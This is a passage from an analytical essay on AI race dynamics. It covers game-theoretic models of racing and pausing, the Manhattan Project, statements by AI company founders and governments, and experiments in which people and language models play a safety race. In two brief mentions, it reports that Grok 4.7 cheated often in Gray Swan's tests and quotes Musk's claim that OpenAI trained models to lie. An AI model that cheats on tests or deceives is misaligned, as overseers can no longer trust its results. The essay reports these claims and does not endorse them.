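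AI is also harder to inspect than most weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that it can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that current tests of what it can do are imprecise. Inspectors who look closely enough to judge safety work will probably also learn how far the rival has got, and that knowledge can itself change the race.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what happens when states learn about each other's capability. Their model adds luck to the one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) always wins. If the two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability:

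e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20.

Revealing capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. If the states discover that they are far apart, the laggard gains little by cutting corners and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If they discover that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. In their model, the race is safest, or at least as safe as under secrecy, when states don't even know their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them.

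They illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed America was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, the launch of the Sputnik satellite showed publicly that the contest was close, and the United States gave new priority to its own delayed satellite programme.

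The missile case only partly fits the model. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Both cases also show a state speeding up, which is weaker than direct evidence that it became less careful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter more as a technology gets closer to working. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk and small leads mattered more. If AGI follows the same pattern, governments should set up inspections early, when a state that learns its rival is close is less likely to speed up in response.

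These results concern knowledge of capability, however, while the suspicious states are wrong about how careful their rivals are. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closer to that problem by letting states differ in how much they mind a disaster. They suggest that democracies may mind more than autocracies, and find that a state invests less in safety when it faces a rival that minds less. A state that only believed its rival minded less would have the same reason to cut safety. But they also find that a race becomes safer, or at least no more dangerous, as states mind a disaster more on average. In their model, a given investment in safety protects every state equally well, so no state has the extra motive to race that comes from thinking its own AGI inherently safer.

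### Agreeing to stop

An agreed pause removes a state's reason to preempt a careless rival, as long as the rival keeps to the pause. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because, in their account, both states would rather stop together than race.

The suspicious states show how much trust this takes. Let k be the chance that the rival keeps to the pause. If both keep to it, nobody builds AGI and each state gets 0. If only one keeps to it, the other wins. If neither does, they race with even chances. Using the mistaken estimates from the start of the section, a state should keep to the pause only if:

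D(0.15k − 0.05) > 0.45(1 + k)

| Severity (D) | Trust needed with the mistaken estimates | Trust needed with the true estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | None |
| 20 | 57% | None |
| 50 | 42% | None |
| 1,000 | 34% | None |

When the states know the true risks, a D of 10 is enough for each to keep to the pause even if it is sure the other won't. When their estimates are mistaken, greater fear lowers the trust each needs in the other, but never below a one-in-three chance that the other will stop. If a state thinks its rival is less likely than that to stop, more fear gives it a stronger reason to break the agreement. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, enough fear can bring the required trust arbitrarily close to zero.

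A pause is also subject to the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because it needs every state to take part and any one of them can end it. If each of two states has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the other is cheating, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them ends the pause by mistake is 19 percent.

A bargain might make restraint easier to trust. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal in which a laggard gives up a dangerous line of research in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. Paying the laggard in cash doesn't work well, because a leader that gets far enough ahead can stop paying, and a laggard that has been paid in full can start racing again. Sharing technology keeps the laggard able to resume the race if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that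 such deals can last even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

Stafford and Trager's model for this is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also helped keep the number low. They also find that when the rewards for winning are high, a deal is possible only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. If the gap is too large, the laggard poses no threat and the leader has little reason to make concessions.

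Such a deal would reassure a leader that fears a careless laggard, but it requires the laggard to let the leader continue alone. In the example of mutual suspicion, the laggard thinks this would carry a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. The laggard would accept the deal only if it were convinced that the leader was careful, or if the leader stopped too.

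## Whether fearful governments and companies have raced

A state might race because it fears that its rival would use AGI to dominate it, or because it fears that its rival would lose control of AGI. Only the second fear produces the saviour premium, so evidence that a frightened government raced doesn't show that the premium was responsible.

When a rival becomes more careful, a state that fears only domination has more reason to race, while a state that fears only an accident has less. Suppose the chance that the rival's AGI is safe rises from 60 to 90 percent. If a state rates the harm of being dominated at 10 and doesn't worry about accidents, the harm it expects from the rival's win rises from 6 to 9. If it instead rates the harm of an accident at 10 and doesn't mind a safe defeat, the harm it expects falls from 4 to 1.

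### The wartime atomic bomb

The American bomb project began with fear that a rival, Germany, would build an atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of such a weapon, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard. Einstein (1939) warned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments. He did not suggest that German scientists might cause an accident.

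Fear of an accident came later, when physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Years after the war, Compton said that Nazi slavery was preferable to the end of mankind, which is an argument for stopping. But according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work at Los Alamos, decided to continue because Germany might be building a bomb too, and to work out the risk as they went. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped if the chance of disaster had exceeded three in a million.

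That figure is doubtful. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought that Buck had misunderstood Compton. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no calculation that could have produced the figure. He also heard through a colleague of Bethe's that Bethe believed Compton had made it up. But Kent notes that Compton is not known to have corrected the story, and infers that he probably did state the figure.

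If Compton meant it, the limit implies an enormous fear of catastrophe. Suppose he thought the project cut the chance of a Nazi victory by ten percentage points. If he would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk for that, he must have considered the end of humanity about 33,000 times as bad as defeat. The limit is also based on the assumption that stopping would avoid the danger. If there had been a 90 percent chance that Germany would test its own bomb with the same risk, stopping would have removed only a tenth of the danger, and the same preferences would have justified a limit of 30 in a million.

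Any danger that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere came from the physics of nitrogen and would have been much the same whichever side set it off, so there was no saviour premium. Neither Compton's remark nor the reported limit suggests that the Allies should test a bomb first because the Germans were more likely to cause such a fire.

The physicists responded to their fear by investigating it. Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin calculated that a fire in the atmosphere would lose energy faster than it produced it, even at temperatures well above those they expected. Kent notes that they still recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Their result meant that the project could continue without a choice between safety and speed, but AGI developers have no comparable calculation.

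The evidence that fear of an accident held Germany back is also weaker than it first appears. Albert Speer's memoir describes Hitler's unease, but it also describes him joking that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. Nautilus attributes Germany's decision to its scientists' doubts that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war.

Bethe's conduct is a clearer case of fear leading someone to race. He thought the hydrogen bomb that Teller proposed was terrible, but he worked on it because he assumed that German scientists would have the same idea and feared that they would build a weapon that worked.

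### After the rival dropped out

By the end of 1942 the Germans had concluded that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Allies, who didn't know this, sabotaged a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water and sent an intelligence team, the Alsos Mission, to find out how far the Germans had got. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, who recalled that documents captured at Strasbourg in November 1944 showed that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research.

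For almost two years, then, the Allies had been racing a country that had largely given up. In the terms used earlier, they put the chance that the rival would go ahead at close to 1 when it was close to 0. They learned of their mistake from the Strasbourg documents eight months before the first test, but they continued the project.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes asking to leave once it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. Others with the same original motive stayed, and the most common reason they gave was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its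 real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

CERN Courier reports that as the fear of a German bomb faded, many Manhattan Project scientists began to worry about a postwar nuclear arms race, but few questioned whether to continue. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon.

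Szilard, the man behind the 1939 letter, was one of those who objected. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) explained that the scientists had feared an atomic attack on America, against which the only defence might be a counterattack with the same weapon, and that Germany's defeat had removed this danger.

The atomic bomb project is good evidence that fear of a rival can start a race and that the race can outlast the fear, but it is not evidence for the saviour premium. It also suggests that proof of a rival's restraint might slow an AGI project less than the models predict, because by then there would be other reasons to continue it.

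### What the founders of AI companies said

AI companies fit the mechanism more closely. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection made public largely through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The fuller text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes Altman's proposal for a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

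Like Tan, Altman assumed that the rival would go ahead regardless, but he did not say why he didn't want Google to be first. A month later, in an email that PC Gamer quotes, he told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also wrote that the future that seemed safest was one in which AI was spread among individuals, which is an argument about who holds power as much as about accidents.

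Musk's worries were also mixed. In April 2026, he testified that OpenAI's founding stemmed from an insult by Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", which suggests someone who unfairly prefers humans to machines (Fortune, 2026). A rival who considers that preference a prejudice might take fewer precautions against losing control, so Musk's worry was close to a fear of carelessness. However, he gave this account more than ten years after the event, in a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose.

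In a more explicit email from 2017, two of Musk's co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told him that they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, "could create an AGI dictatorship". The line appears in the index of trial exhibits at Tech Emails. Greater care at DeepMind would not have eased this fear of domination, because a dictator needs AGI that obeys. Sutskever and Brockman also feared that Musk could gain the same kind of control through OpenAI.

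A promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter fits the fear of accidents much better. OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A developer that races only to keep AGI out of careless hands should be willing to promise this, unlike one that races for power. But OpenAI decides which rivals qualify, and a company that believes it is the most careful may never find one that does.

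Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has made the careless-rival argument most directly. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. This has the main parts of Tan's argument: a rival will not stop, the rival cares less about safety, and the developer decides to compete for that reason. But Anthropic published the document five years after it was founded, and a developer can stay at the frontier without going as fast as it can.

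Musk also gave distrust of a rival's methods as a reason to build a competing system when he announced his plan in 2023 for the company that became xAI. He complained that OpenAI was training its models to lie, and argued that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it.

These statements are better evidence that people use the argument than that it motivates them, because a company that presents itself as the safe alternative will find it easier to attract staff, money and public sympathy. The private emails are more convincing evidence of motive, although Altman was trying to win Musk's support when he wrote his.

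The founding of these companies also looks like a case of mutual suspicion among more than two players. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, and Anthropic and xAI began as alternatives to OpenAI. Each new company added a competitor, and its founders' confidence did not guarantee safer models. In Gray Swan's tests, Grok 4.7, from Musk's xAI, cheated far more often than OpenAI's best model.

### What governments have said

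American officials have mostly talked about power. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI strategy "Winning the Race" and made global dominance its aim. In an interview in May 2025, the *New York Times* asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it became too dangerous. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then find themselves enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. Vance was considering whether to yield or race, but the danger he saw in yielding was a Chinese victory.

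Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came closer to the subject of carelessness when CAISI published its tests of DeepSeek's models. He could have cited the models' weak safeguards to argue that China could not be trusted to build AGI safely, but he instead stressed American dominance and the danger of relying on foreign AI. That danger would be a reason not to buy Chinese models even if nobody were racing.

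Chinese officials have described the danger differently. The official 2025 warning against unchecked global competition was about the hurry effect, not one careless country. That July, Premier Li Qiang expressed a fear of being shut out when he told the World AI Conference that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The Chinese AI regulator's warning about loss of control concerned AI systems in general.

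None of these statements gives the other country's carelessness as a reason to go faster. The selection is small, and officials may say things in private that they leave out of speeches. A government that feared both a rival's domination and its carelessness might also prefer to talk about domination, which is easier to explain to voters. But neither Vance nor Lutnick made the argument about a careless rival, though each had an obvious chance to do so.

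If a government already wants to race because it fears domination, a saviour premium would be hard to detect in its conduct, because it would only reinforce a decision already made. The best evidence would be a government that slowed down after learning that its rival had become safer but was still just as powerful.

### People and language models in an invented race

Experiments can separate motives more clearly. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for their July 2026 study, which provided the evidence about players who fall behind, and 340 finished. Each pair played at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2. A winner could then lose everything earned in the race. The probability of that loss was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player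 had chosen the unsafe option.

That maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent. The table gives the average payoffs, calculated here from the rules, for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

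At a 10 percent risk, a player does better by being unsafe whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, a player does best by matching the rival, as in an assurance game. Greater danger changes the game roughly as the models of restraint predict, at least between these two simple strategies.

People's behaviour changed much less. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe option 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. The difference between the 10 percent group and the other two was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after the researchers accounted for other factors, including what had happened earlier in the race. The researchers had also added the 10 percent group later, and far more of its members came from South Africa.

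Before the race, people chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. This single choice was the measure of their attitude to risk, and it did not predict their unsafe choices.

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time, while the seven models in the main comparison ranged from 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 percent (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). The next table shows how five of these models responded to the maximum risk.

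| Share of unsafe choices when the maximum risk is | People, from the second round | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 80.1% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 69.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the danger grew, while the two GPT models showed no clear trend. Claude Opus 5 changed most sharply, choosing the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

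Pham and colleagues also gave some models a persona, a sentence in the prompt describing how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Moving from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, there was almost no correlation (−0.015) between the gamble they had chosen and their unsafe play.

The researchers stress that the gamble and the persona are different. The gamble measures a person's attitude before the game, whereas the persona is an instruction the model receives throughout. Anyone who uses language models to simulate a fearful government therefore risks getting back whatever the prompt told the model to do.

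It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the race. In a separate check, an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97.4 percent of questions about the rules but only 22.2 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. Because that model was not one of the seven, the result is more a reason for caution about the method than a measure of their ability.

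### An experiment that would test the mechanism

In both experiments, a setback hurt only the player who caused it, so a player who let a rival win was safe from that rival's mistakes. Raising the risk could give a player a reason to be careful, but not a reason to obstruct a reckless opponent.

A better test would vary how careful the rival is and make both sides share the setback. Suppose each participant starts with £12 and faces a computer that always goes ahead. The participant can yield, in which case the computer wins, or pay a fee to race for a £2 prize with an even chance of winning. If the winner's technology fails, there is no prize and the participant loses either £2 or £10, whoever won.

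The participant's own risk of failure is 10 percent. A careless computer has a 40 percent risk if the participant races and 30 percent if not, as in the general example. A careful one has a 10 percent risk if the participant races and 5 percent if not. The researchers would ask for the highest fee that each participant would pay to race. For someone who simply maximised expected earnings, the answers would be:

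| Type of setback and rival | Highest fee if failure costs £2 | Highest fee if failure costs £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared setback, careless rival | £1.00 | £1.40 |
| Shared setback, careful rival | £0.80 | £0.40 |
| Private setback, either rival | £0.80 | £0.40 |

If the mechanism is right, a worse failure will raise the fee in the first row and lower it in the other two. If the fee fell in all three, people would be treating a shared danger as though they could escape it by yielding. The fee should fall both with a private setback and with a careful rival, so a game with only private setbacks can't reveal the effect.

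The same design could measure the fear of domination. If the participant also had to pay £2 whenever the computer won without an accident, the highest fee would rise by £0.80 against the careless rival and by £1.00 against the careful one. Participants who feared defeat would therefore raise their fee more against the careful rival, while those who feared an accident would raise it more against the careless one.

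Another version could pair participants with each other, hide the true risks, and show each person a few test results for both sides. The researchers could make the two players' results equally good and see whether each still judged the other more careless. If so, a larger loss from failure could raise the fees both were willing to pay, even though neither was safer than the other.
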